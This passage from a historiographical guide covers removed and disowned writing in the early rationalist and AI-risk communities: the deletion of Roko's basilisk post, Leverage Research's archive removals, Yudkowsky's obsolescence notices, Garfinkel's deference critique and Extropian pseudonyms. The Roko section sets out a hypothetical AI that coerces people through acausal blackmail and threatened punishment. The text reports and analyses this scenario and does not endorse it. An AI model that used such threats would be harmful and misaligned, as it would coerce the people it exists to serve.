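### What each kind of removal leaves behind

LessWrong and the EA Forum share much of their software, so removals look similar on both.

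| What happened | What other readers see | Where the text may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The author deleted it | A stub, a blanked comment or nothing | Replies, quotations and snapshots |
| A moderator deleted it | A stub or nothing, and perhaps an entry in a log | The author's account and snapshots |
| The author retracted it | The full text, struck through or with a note | The page itself |
| The author returned it to draft | An error message | The author's drafts and snapshots |
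| A web archive excluded the site | A notice in the archive, while the live site may be unchanged | Other archives and private copies |

Someone blanked two comments on the EA Forum post *Leverage Research* (2018), leaving only a full stop in each, but the replies are intact. One commenter insists in reply that power imbalances "are not just all in my head", so the missing comment probably suggested that they were. This is only a guess, since people often paraphrase an opponent unfairly.

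Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter wrote that Leverage probably employed "a whole lot" of people with racist views. The commenter later marked that phrase as no longer endorsed, reduced the estimate to perhaps five, and apologised. Both versions are on the page, and quoting only the first misrepresents the commenter's final view. Yudkowsky has similarly withdrawn some of his old essays by adding a notice and leaving the text online.

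Deleting an account can remove the author's name from posts that stay online. In LessWrong's *LW Moderation*, an index of posts about how the site is run, an April 2024 post asking about recent bans is credited only to "[deleted]", but still has its title, date and 83 comments. An author can also take down a whole blog, as Scott Alexander did with Slate Star Codex in 2020.

Authors can usually still read what moderators remove. In the older thread *Meta deletion policy*, one user complained that a forum shouldn't destroy its users' writing, and another replied that people could still see their own banned comments. LessWrong's current moderators say authors keep access to anything the team deletes. It is therefore worth asking the author for a missing post before searching for unofficial copies.

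LessWrong announced a public moderation log in June 2018, according to its *LW Moderation*, and later added a section for rejected content. Also in 2018, the site let some authors delete comments without leaving a stub, partly because one banned user had left more than 100 comments under a single post. The log can show that a deletion happened but may not include the deleted text, and it doesn't help with the site's early years.

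A post returned to draft is easy to mistake for a deleted one. Its author can publish it again, perhaps with changes, so a historian should check a republished post's date and wording against an older copy.

Alternative front ends are of limited use for finding removed posts. GreaterWrong draws its text from LessWrong's database, so finding a post on both sites doesn't independently confirm its text. One of GreaterWrong's developers also said that readers shouldn't expect it to undo LessWrong's moderation. But web archives may have saved the GreaterWrong page when they failed to save the LessWrong one. In the 2020 thread *Can I archive content from lesswrong.com on the wayback machine*, a LessWrong developer recommended archiving GreaterWrong for this reason. For a post deleted since then, it is worth searching web archives for both addresses.

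### Roko's post of July 2010

The best-known deletion in the field's history is of a post by a LessWrong user called Roko. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article by critics of LessWrong, gives the post's title as "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" and its date as 23 July 2010.

Roko was writing about the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build, which would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Such an AI would prevent a great deal of suffering, so it would want to exist as early as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give more, so the threat could work before the AI existed. People who had thought about the threat would be the most likely targets.

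The argument relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if its choice also determined any accurate prediction of that choice. Two such agents can cooperate without communicating, because each can work out what the other will do. Roko argued that a later agent could use the same mutual prediction to blackmail an earlier one.

An obvious objection is that punishing people once the AI exists uses up resources and can't change what they did. In a 2014 Reddit reply, which LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes at length, Yudkowsky added that a blackmailer would prefer to be believed without having to carry out the threat. He thought nobody on Earth had the detailed knowledge of the AI needed to rule out a bluff.

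Roko suggested that donors could find a way out by buying a lottery ticket and committing to donate any winnings, since on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics some version of them would win. In the comments, Roko also concluded that the plan for AI design should change from CEV to something that couldn't use threats against people trying to reduce existential risk. Another commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, and Roko sided with the mob.

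Yudkowsky replied furiously, partly in capitals, and called Roko an idiot. He said people should ignore all blackmail of this kind, and that thinking about it in enough detail was the only thing that could give a distant AI a motive to carry out the threat. He wrote that he was banning the post to spare readers nightmares and to avoid creating that motive. Roko had reported that someone at the Singularity Institute was already having nightmares about the idea.

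According to RationalWiki, the post and its whole discussion were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice in their place saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false. He also banned the topic. Roko then deleted the rest of his own posts and comments and left, so the missing material includes both a moderator's deletions and an author's. In December 2010 he returned under another name to say he wished he had never come across the ideas that led to the post.

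The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators also removed later discussions, including many arguments against Roko's idea, and anxious readers had fewer places to find these arguments. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because such readers were emailing them for help. For several years the article was the main account of the affair, partly because LessWrong's users couldn't publish one on their own site.

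### Yudkowsky's later explanation

By 2014 Yudkowsky was calling the removal a foolish reaction. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article in a journal of religious studies, dates one of his Reddit comments on it to 4 August of that year. He explained that he had been shocked to see someone publish an idea that, by that person's own account, could get readers tortured. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version was right, but he had worried that some unknown variant might be, and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it.

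This partly fits the 2010 comment. Even then he doubted that anyone knew enough about such an AI to be in danger, and according to the notice he hoped the idea was false. But he also wrote that it takes cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that he was disheartened that people clever enough to do so weren't clever enough to keep quiet about it. He seems to have been more alarmed by Roko's own post than he later remembered. The comment is the better source for his reasons in July 2010, because he wrote it within hours of the post and before the affair had damaged the site's reputation. The later account is still useful for views he took for granted and didn't write down, such as that an AI following CEV would never torture anyone.

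In November 2014, after the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, moderators of a Reddit forum deleted a reply of his own for breaking a rule about being nice. Readers noted in *Todays xkcd* that the text was still on his user page and that somebody had pasted a copy elsewhere. The moderators then restored the main comment.

### Judging the unofficial copies

To judge a copy, a historian needs to know who made it, when, and from what, and whether an independent copy agrees with it. A historian can answer these questions reasonably well for the surviving texts of Roko's post and Yudkowsky's reply, but not equally well for both.

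RationalWiki's editors disliked LessWrong, which gave them a reason to preserve embarrassing material and to choose the most lurid passages. They cite a cached copy of the post and screenshots of Yudkowsky's reply and notice. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites RationalWiki's page as Roko's original post, so it is not an independent source for the post. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* gives the same title and date, but it may not be independent either, because its editors may have relied on the same copy.

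LessWrong's writers had the opposite motive, since they wanted to correct RationalWiki. Both sites' articles quote the paragraph in which Roko describes the punishment, and the sentences they share match word for word. RationalWiki leaves out two sentences, which say that the threat would act as an incentive to donate and that CEV might behave this way. LessWrong leaves out a passage predicting "a living hell" for the less generous half of the people working on existential risk. Neither article could have got its whole quotation from the other, and a historian can combine the two to recover more of the paragraph than either prints.

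The LessWrong and RationalWiki articles both quote Yudkowsky's reply with the same slip, "toACTUALLY", with no space. Either he made it himself or both quotations go back to one faulty transcription. LessWrong prints much more of the reply, so its writers must have had a fuller text than RationalWiki's quotation. A third copy, on Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes, has "l'm not sure / know" where LessWrong has "I'm not sure I know". Software that reads text from images often makes mistakes like these, so this copy probably comes from a screenshot.

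| Copy | Who made it | Source | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationalWiki | Critics of LessWrong | A cached page and screenshots | The post, the reply and the removal notice |
| LessWrong | Users of the site, in 2015 | Not stated | A longer text of the reply |
| Know Your Meme | Its contributors | Probably a screenshot | Checking the wording of the reply |

If all three texts of the reply come from one screenshot, their agreement shows only that people copied it carefully, and a forger would have needed to fake only that image. But forgery is very unlikely, because Yudkowsky has confirmed that he yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post, and LessWrong's own article accepts the text. The removal notice is less well supported, since RationalWiki quotes it but LessWrong doesn't, and its exact words depend on one screenshot.

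A crawler's snapshot of the LessWrong page from before the deletion would be better than any of these. The blog item *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* says that the Internet Archive has the discussions. A historian should check whether the archived page is LessWrong's own or a later copy by someone else, and whether it dates from the few hours when the post was up. Even a genuine snapshot would include only the comments and votes that had arrived when it was captured.

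Paraphrases need the same care. RationalWiki says that in a post from the previous day, Roko wrote about donors whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away too much money. But the passage it quotes in a footnote is about one person under pressure to participate less in existential risk, and RationalWiki acknowledges there that the quotation doesn't mention money.

People first called the affair "the Forbidden Post". The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from February 2011, so a search for it will miss the first six months of discussion.

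### Did LessWrong's readers believe it?

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote of LessWrong's users, "Yes they really do believe that." A 2014 Slate article said that at least some members accepted every premise. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, written after Yudkowsky's 2025 book on AI, still calls the basilisk a "belief" that comes from his website.

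The deleted comments are the best evidence of what happened in July 2010. RationalWiki reports that some commenters thought reading the post had put them at risk, but that the thread also contained "extensive refutation" and many excellent counterarguments. LessWrong's article also says that users broadly rejected the argument. Since RationalWiki's editors had reason to make the readers look credulous, their concession is stronger evidence than LessWrong's defence of itself.

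The emails RationalWiki received prove that some readers were distressed, but they can't show how many, because people who found the idea silly had no reason to write. The distressed readers didn't necessarily believe the idea either, since some were fairly sure it was wrong.

RationalWiki also quotes the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, in which 331 of 1,606 respondents, or 21%, said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk. More than half of those added that they worried about everything. The survey also asked whether Roko's argument was correct:

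| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

Eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Of those who answered a question on how long they had worried, about 6% said a day or more.

These people chose to take part, and they answered six years after the post. Many had learned of the argument from outsiders, including 314 who said they had read it on RationalWiki. Slightly more, 323, named Roko's post. That is surprisingly high for a post that was up for less than four hours, so many of them had probably read a copy.

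Most LessWrong readers therefore did not believe the argument in 2016, and the evidence from the thread suggests that most did not in 2010 either. A small minority did believe it, and some people suffered over it. Nobody can now work out what share of readers believed it in 2010, because the ban stopped people from saying what they thought.

Critics also often get the purpose of the argument backwards. The introduction to RationalWiki's article presents the basilisk as a reason to support developing such an AI, but Roko was giving a reason not to build it as planned. The article acknowledges this further down.

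### Leverage Research and the Wayback Machine

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. The institute studied psychology and ways to improve the world, and recruited from the effective altruism movement. A 2018 EA Forum post about Leverage reported that the Wayback Machine had excluded the institute's website. One commenter was confident that Leverage had arranged this, because other sites linked to archived copies of its documents and those links no longer worked.

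The dead links are good evidence that the copies were once available, but they don't show who had them removed. According to the encyclopedia article *Wayback Machine*, the archive has long honoured removal requests from site owners. An instruction on the live site could also once hide its old pages, as happened with Reid's blog. But the archive can also exclude pages without a request from the owner. Robertson, in *Kiwi farms internet archive backup removal* (2022), reports that a forum's archived pages disappeared after a campaign against it, and a search for them returned the standard notice that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine", with no reason given.

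For Leverage, better evidence came in 2019 from Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had recently joined to help with its external communications. When an EA Forum reader asked why Leverage had scrubbed itself from the archive, she said it had removed material on Anders's psychological theory, a long-term plan, and a version of the website about saving the world. She explained that people kept finding old versions and reacting badly, and removing everything seemed the easiest solution. She thought this had been a mistake, since it only made people more curious. She said these decisions were made before she joined, but a statement by the institute's own representative is still much stronger evidence than an inference from broken links.

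Yudkowsky had said he was protecting readers, whereas Leverage, on this account, was protecting itself from misunderstanding. So the removed pages probably included the institute's most ambitious claims, and a history based on its later website would make it look more modest than it had been. The commenter found some of the earlier material elsewhere: a 2013 copy of the site outside the Wayback Machine, a version of the plan and an early paper on the theory. Each needs the same checks as the copies of Roko's post.

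An exclusion isn't always permanent. Archive Team's volunteer-maintained *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Former exclusions* records that Tom's Hardware was excluded in August 2022 and available again a year later, so an excluded address is worth trying again before publishing. A gap in a site's snapshots is weaker evidence of deliberate removal than an exclusion. EBU's *Advanced Wayback Machine and archival OSINT*, a guide for journalists, says that gaps often point to an exclusion or an attempted clean-up, but for a small personal site the crawler may not have visited.

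### Whether to use what someone deleted

The case for respecting a deletion is strongest when the writer was a private person. Roko removed years of posts and comments, most of them unrelated to the basilisk. People who wrote for a few hundred readers didn't agree to have every remark kept for good. Republishing a deleted text can also hurt people other than its author. Roko's post of 22 July describes the strain on somebody else's relationship.

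Deleting a post also affects everyone who replied to it. When Yudkowsky removed Roko's post, he removed the objections to it too, which left the site's critics to tell the story. Historians who refused to use any deleted text would have to rely on such accounts, or on whatever an institution chose to leave up.

European Union law falls between these two. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. There are exceptions for freedom of expression and for historical research, but the research exception applies only as far as erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Article 89 also requires safeguards, including collecting only the data needed for the research and using pseudonyms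 where workable. Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with academic and journalistic writing, so the rules vary between countries.

The GDPR protects living people, so an institute such as Leverage can't use Article 17 to remove its old plans, though a staff member named in them might have a claim. The regulation doesn't cover Finney's emails because he is dead, though a national law might. If a forum erases a post at its author's request, a historian who has a copy isn't automatically obliged to destroy it, because the historian's reasons for keeping it must be assessed separately.

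On those terms, a historian of moderation on LessWrong can justify quoting Roko's post of 23 July, because the affair can't be explained without it and Roko has gone on discussing the argument in public, comparing it in 2020 to Pascal's wager. Publishing all his deleted comments would be much harder to justify. The passage about the relationship can be left out, since it isn't needed to explain the ban.

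## Interpreting authors' statements that their old writing is obsolete

Yudkowsky has told readers at least six times to disregard some of his old writing, and he has given different cutoffs for what is obsolete.

Yudkowsky's best-known notice was on his homepage. In an early version, he called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete". He told readers to assume that "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'" had written anything from 2001 or earlier, and described 2002 to 2003 as "an iffy call". A reader quoted a different version in June 2022. It has the same cut-off and joke about the name but doesn't mention 2002 or 2003, and in it Yudkowsky adds that he doesn't share the other person's opinions. On a separate page about the singularity, he called everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

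The other three notices each cover a single text. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that much of the plan had become obsolete since he founded the Singularity Institute that July. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), an essay on whether very long-lived minds would run out of fun, now opens by referring readers to a newer series on LessWrong. A LessWrong commenter mentioned a big "obsolete" warning on *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), his statement of what people working towards the singularity had in common.

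### Dating the notices

Few of these notices are dated, but most contain clues to when they were written. The notice on the *Plan* is the easiest to date because the page lists its last modification as 25 April 2001.

The reader who copied out the early homepage wording also asked which of Yudkowsky's ideas about AI he had abandoned. Someone answered that they had "information from the future" and linked to a post from September 2008. The joke makes sense only if the question was asked before that post, so the early wording was probably on the homepage before September 2008.

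The page about the singularity has conflicting clues about its date. It mentions a book "now supposed to come out in late 2006", but it calls the institute MIRI, a name adopted in 2013. Someone may have updated only the name, as seems to have happened in the SL4 mirror. In that case the notice could be from around 2006, and archived snapshots might narrow the range.

| Notice | What it covers | Likely date |
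|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity* | Much of that document | July 2000 to April 2001 |
| Homepage, early wording | 2001 or earlier, and perhaps 2002 to 2003 | Before 19 September 2008 |
| Page about the singularity | 2002 or earlier | About 2006, with later edits |
| *The Singularitarian Principles* | That essay | Between April 2001 and about 2011 |
| *Singularity Fun Theory* | That essay | 2009 or later, since it names LessWrong |
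| Homepage, later wording | 2001 or earlier | By June 2022 |

Whether a text from 2002 counts as obsolete depends on which notice the reader applies. *Singularity Fun Theory*, from 25 January 2002, is obsolete according to the singularity page, a doubtful case under the homepage's early wording, and outside the cut-off in the homepage's later wording.

Even "completely obsolete" overstates what Yudkowsky thought. On the same page, he lists *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter he wrote in 2002. He says he no longer considers its theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but that it is still "a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence evolved. An author's comment on a particular text is better evidence of what they think of it than a blanket statement that includes it.

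A LessWrong user who compiled a timeline of Yudkowsky's publications wrote that, to their knowledge, everything he had written on AI before 2006 was obsolete. That would include *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which none of Yudkowsky's own cut-offs covers.

### Which views had changed

The notice on the *Plan* is about strategy. Yudkowsky had wanted volunteers to develop the core of an AI as open-source software, and companies to build an industry around it. By April 2001 he expected a private team to do the work instead. He explained that building a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it is smarter than people, might take fewer resources now that he understood it better.

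He had also become more optimistic about how soon a seed AI would surpass people. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate, but by 2001 his institute's best guess was 2008 or 2010. So when he first labelled his own writing obsolete, he was moving further towards the forecasts that critics later held against him.

The later notices reflect a different change. The *Principles*, as revised on 19 April 2001, defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create it as fast as possible, before anyone fought a war with nanotechnology. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical", and he still thought this "probably true". He also suggested that creating superintelligence might be a goal everyone could share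 even if it were certain to exterminate humanity.

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* two months later. In it, he wrote that failure could do unlimited harm and that the future of humanity was at stake. He also included a version of what became a standard illustration of AI risk, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. He attributed the scenario to sceptics and thought an AI that fully understood human judgements about friendliness might avoid it.

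Both texts predate every cut-off, although they differ on how dangerous AI is. A historian who skipped *Creating Friendly AI* because its author had disowned it would date the Riemann scenario too late.

A notice that a text is obsolete doesn't change what its author believed earlier, so a historian can accurately write that in April 2001 Yudkowsky thought superintelligent minds would probably be highly ethical, and that by September 2008 he considered this a serious mistake. It would be wrong to omit the first belief because he later rejected it, or to present it as his current view.

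The date on an early essay can also mislead. A LessWrong reader noticed that "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, mentions the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000. The earliest version another reader could find was one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000. Without an older copy, a historian can't assume that a sentence in the essay shows what Yudkowsky thought at 16 or 17.

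### Retrospective posts as memory

In September 2008 Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of posts that LessWrong groups as "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), from 30 September. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which *Seq Rerun The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* dates to 19 September, he wrote that his more embarrassing error had been to take "a mysterious view of morality". He called his past selves "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001", much as he treated his younger self as somebody else on his homepage.

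Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 posts about his earlier views are evidence of how he saw his past at that time. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he warned that memory fades and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He remembered the important events but wasn't sure of their order, "let alone what year". He also said that he couldn't stand reading his old writing. His reluctance to reread it makes the posts less accurate but more useful for comparison with the old essays, since he was probably not copying his account from them.

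Yudkowsky's memory of his views on morality fits the older texts. According to the posts, he hadn't admitted in 2001 that his 1997 view was wrong in any important way, and even in 2002 he wasn't sure that his original plan would have failed. The "probably true" of April 2001 agrees with this. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) contains an earlier stage of the same reasoning. He gave a moderate probability to the idea that life is meaningless and a superintelligence would realise this and stop acting. He didn't worry about this because if nothing matters, it makes no difference what anyone does, so the possibility shouldn't affect any decision.

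His account of the open-source plan fits less well. In 2008 he described dropping the plan as one of the few changes he made after realising that AI could be dangerous. The notice from 2000 or 2001 gives only a practical reason, that a private team might now be enough. He may have had both reasons and written down only one, but the notice is the better source for why he changed the plan because he wrote it within months of the decision.

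One LessWrong user later summarised this as an epiphany in the early 2000s, when Yudkowsky saw that two equally intelligent AIs could have opposite goals. Yudkowsky's posts describe a slower change. He complained that he had made many small adjustments to his opinions, so no single moment forced him to rethink his plans, and his whole position collapsed only later. He did name a moment when his "folly broke", but he first said how unsure he was about the dates.

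### Copies without the notice

A notice that an author adds to an old text won't appear in copies that other people made earlier. The mirror textfiles.meulie.net has at least three of the early texts. Its copy of *Singularity Analysis* retains the author's permission to copy the document, provided that people omit nothing, mark any changes and link to the original. The ban on omissions is a reason to expect that the copy is complete, but it doesn't prove that it is.

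The mirrored *Principles* and *Plan* are marked "All rights reserved" at the top and don't include the permission given in the 1998 essay. A historian who wants to republish them shouldn't assume that the essay's terms apply.

The mirrored *Principles* also has no "obsolete" warning, probably because someone copied it before Yudkowsky added one. The mirrored *Plan* has its notice because he had written one by April 2001. A copy's lack of a notice is therefore no evidence that the author still agreed with the text. This is also true of official reissues, since the front of MIRI's edition of *Creating Friendly AI* has no warning that Yudkowsky considers the work obsolete.

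### A reader who took the joke literally

One LessWrong user, commenting on the timeline of Yudkowsky's publications, asked why it left out "Barney vs. the Federation", which he had supposedly written at 14. A second user replied that it was by "another person with the same name", and linked to a comment by Yudkowsky as evidence.

The first user retracted the claim for the time being, but pointed out that an Eliezer Shlomo Yudkowsky had posted the text in 1993, when Yudkowsky was about 13, and that he seemed to mention it in a footnote elsewhere. The user suggested that the comment might have meant only that Yudkowsky was no longer much like the boy who wrote the text. The second user agreed, and admitted reading Yudkowsky's attempt to distance himself from his youth too literally. But LessWrong had no way to undo a retraction, so the correct attribution remained marked as withdrawn.

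The middle name and the date were enough to show that there was only one Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anyone who stopped at the first reply, or relied on a program that collected statements about authorship, would have wrongly concluded that there were two.

### Honest correction or "brand control"

In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong thread from around 2011, a user asked whether *Creating Friendly AI* was still worth reading. Someone answered that Yudkowsky didn't think so, but that Michael Anissimov, who worked at SIAI, did. One commenter, who had also published a lot of writing that no longer reflected their views, agreed that the work was obsolete but knew people at SIAI who thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else.

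Another, more suspicious commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had condemned, deleted or refused to release many excellent works, and called this "brand control". Their example was the *Principles*, which they said had a warning only because a few sentences favoured the singularity in general rather than a "friendly" one.

The text doesn't support that example. The essay's definition of a Singularitarian includes support for creating greater-than-human intelligence, and several of its sections contain arguments for speed and against suppressing technology. Someone who had come to think that most such intelligences would be lethal had good reason to put a warning on the whole essay.

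The complaint about deletion is stronger, because deleting a text makes readers rely on the author's description of it, while a warning lets them judge it for themselves. Yudkowsky may have cared about both accuracy and his reputation, and we can't tell from the notices how much each mattered. But he probably wouldn't have published a series of posts about his own folly if he had cared only about his reputation.

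Nick Bostrom has labelled his old work more precisely than a single cut-off date would allow. On his website, he calls one text "an obsolete introduction but with a more recent postscript", another "very early work" and his master's thesis in philosophy "boring". He recommends a book in place of his doctoral dissertation, and he notes in *Some additional old, moldy items* that one paper would have needed major revising. These labels show that he found the thesis dull, which is different from thinking it wrong.

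### Garfinkel's argument from early predictions

In 2022 the notices became part of an argument about how far to trust Yudkowsky on AI risk. He had recently published an essay suggesting that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, so humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) replied that readers shouldn't be frightened by this merely because Yudkowsky believed it.

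Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accepted that people new to a subject reasonably defer to those who have studied it for longer, but he thought the degree of deference should depend partly on a person's record. He thought Yudkowsky's record on technological risk was mixed at best, and that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic claims too confidently. He concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other smart person who had spent a long time on AI risk. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

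He gave six examples. The table adds whether Yudkowsky's notices cover them.

| Example | Period | Garfinkel's verdict | Covered by a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | 1999 | Wrong | Yes |
| His small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong | Yes |
| A small team with little computing power could cause a sudden, enormous jump in AI | 2008 | Overconfident | No |
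| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | By the early 2010s | Overconfident | No |
| "Coherence arguments" were a strong reason to fear AI | Mid-2010s | Overconfident | No |
| He hadn't acknowledged this mixed record | Up to 2022 | A reason to trust him less | In part |

Coherence arguments start from theorems showing that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of rational choice acts as if it were maximising a single measure of value. Some people inferred that advanced AI would pursue its goals single-mindedly. Garfinkel thought later critics had shown that the theorems imply little about how real systems will behave.

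The two clear failures are the two that Yudkowsky had disowned. He still held the views in the next three examples, so, as one critic pointed out, he had nothing to retract. Garfinkel could argue that those views were wrong, but not that Yudkowsky had failed to admit a change of mind.

### The objections on youth and selection

The same critic compared the first two examples to digging up someone's high-school essays. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time, and his homepage had long told readers to disregard that period. The critic added that as a teenager he had believed that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year.

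Another commenter replied that disavowing an opinion doesn't remove a failed prediction from someone's record. That is true, but the record matters here only as a guide to the future, and someone who has learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel looked for a passage in which Yudkowsky explained what he had learned from his fear of nanotechnology, but found none. He thought Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes was mainly about why he had taken so long to worry about AI.

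That is a little unfair to the 2008 posts, in which Yudkowsky did criticise his younger self for rushing ahead with his best idea instead of admitting that he didn't know how to build a safe AI. He was admitting overconfidence, though not about dates. The critic also found a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky quotes the 1999 forecasts of a "certain teenaged futurist", evidently himself. He says that almost nobody attached probabilities to forecasts then, and credits the teenager with being wrong plainly enough to notice.

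The objection about selection is harder to answer. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 bold predictions and 40 come true. The ten failures would more than fill a list like Garfinkel's, so the list means little unless readers know how many predictions it leaves out. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, added that people who make few bold claims leave few failures to find. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

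Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start. He also said he hadn't fully read some of the texts, and gave himself about a 50% chance of wanting to correct something. One quotation did need more context. Garfinkel quoted the dates 2008 and 2010 without the original text's qualification that the forecast is "only a guess" and depends heavily on funding. The omission makes the forecast look more confident than it was.

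### Garfinkel's corrections and Karnofsky's example

After the discussion, Garfinkel published a list of changes he would make. He would either defend his conclusion about deference properly or drop it, and present the examples simply as some evidence about reliability. He would also clarify his point about sudden jumps in AI, and either add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or leave it out.

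He also explained that the examples came from old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, which he had read a few years earlier to learn the history of the field. That reading left him thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. When he wrote the post, he used the first examples that came to mind, then realised that he couldn't show they were typical. A historian can easily make the same mistake, because the most startling messages in an archive are the easiest to remember.

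He stood by his view that the record suggests a bias. He argued that founding an organisation and devoting years to preventing extinction by nanotechnology was very unlike writing a bad school essay. He was right on that point. The early forecasts are stronger evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than a passing remark would be, because they guided what he did.

Garfinkel contrasted Yudkowsky with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was at first publicly rather dismissive of AI risk. After he came to take it seriously, he wrote a document analysing why he had dismissed it and what he had learned. Garfinkel saw this as a reason to trust Karnofsky's future judgement more.

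An explanation like this is more useful to a historian than a cut-off date, because it identifies the belief that changed and gives reasons the historian can compare with the earlier texts. It is still a recollection, so it needs the same checks as Yudkowsky's 2008 posts. In those posts, Yudkowsky tried just as seriously to explain a change of mind, but he focused mostly on a different mistake. He wrote at length about why he had expected superintelligence to be good, and much less about why he had expected nanotechnology by 2010.

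## Identifying authors and protecting pseudonyms

On 15 August 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he was thinking of changing his name. He said it was hard to pronounce, and he also wanted to outrun "the posts you made when you were fourteen", as he thought every child of the digital age must. He said he might use his middle name or something new like "Ben Abard". He kept his name, which is one reason readers could later connect him with the text from 1993. If he had changed it, a historian searching for "Yudkowsky" might have concluded that he left the list in 2000 and that the posts under his new name were by a different prolific writer.

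### Anonymous, pseudonymous, renamed and shared

An anonymous message has no name linking it to others, so a historian can't tell whether two such messages have the same author. A pseudonym provides that link even if nobody knows the writer's legal name. It also lets readers judge a writer by earlier posts, which mattered on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* explains that Usenet had no editors to check posts, so readers relied on what they knew of a writer's expertise, record and motives.

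*What's in a Name?* (Marx, 1999) also distinguishes pseudonyms that an intermediary can trace to a person from those that nobody can trace. Most forum names are traceable, because whoever runs the site has an email address for the account. The Extropians list went further in November 2000, when More asked posters who weren't members of the Extropy Institute for their true name and a telephone number he could verify. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, objected in *Approval Procedure* (Assange, 2000) that demanding identification meant demanding the ability to retaliate, and said More should just moderate the list. More had called the rule temporary. While it lasted, a pseudonym could hide a new writer from other subscribers but probably not from him.

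Many Extropians changed their names. McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People* that More's original surname was O'Connor, and called his girlfriend Nancie Clark. Clark is Natasha Vita-More, who announced the institute's plans in 2006. A mirrored copy of the *Transhumanist FAQ* credits her with a 1982 statement under the newer name. It also describes "FM-2030" as teaching in New York in 1966, with his earlier name, F.M. Esfandiary, in brackets. Works from those years may well be under the older names, so a historian should search for both and cite the one printed on the work. But someone with an unusual name may not have chosen it for the movement. Romana Machado took hers from a *Doctor Who* character before she became interested in Extropian ideas.

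One subscriber posted as "altamira" until August 2000, when she announced that she was returning to her original first name and would be Barbara Lamar. Sabine Stoeckel congratulated her and quoted the announcement. By November, More was referring to points that "Barbara Lamar" had made. A program that counts authors by sender name would count her twice. She also mentioned two earlier full names, which a historian compiling her messages should search for but has no reason to print.

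Forum software can cause the opposite problem by changing the name on old posts. Scott Alexander first wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. The site now shows "Scott Alexander" above those posts, but the commenters below address Yvain, so a reader could think the commenters were talking to somebody else.

Several people may have written under an organisation's account, and a post that begins "we think" doesn't show which of them wrote it. Shared computers also make writers hard to identify. In August 2000 some Extropians were trying to trace a message that James Wetterau considered libellous. It seemed to come from a public library, which checked users' identity cards and logged their 30-minute sessions. One subscriber thought the sender was all but identified, but Wetterau pointed out that somebody at home could have broken into the library's computer or faked its address.

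### Grading the evidence for an attribution

One copy of a message from 24 June 2000 about the early list's ban on archives has neither a sender nor a signature. Atkins (2000) replied the next day in *Pseudonymous lists Re* and quoted the whole message, including the "Hal" at the end. Hal Finney almost certainly wrote the original message. It contains a proposal based on cryptography, which was his field, and according to CryptoCoinsNews, he described the same policy as "quasi-secrecy" in 2006. A mailbox file with the sender's address would be better evidence.

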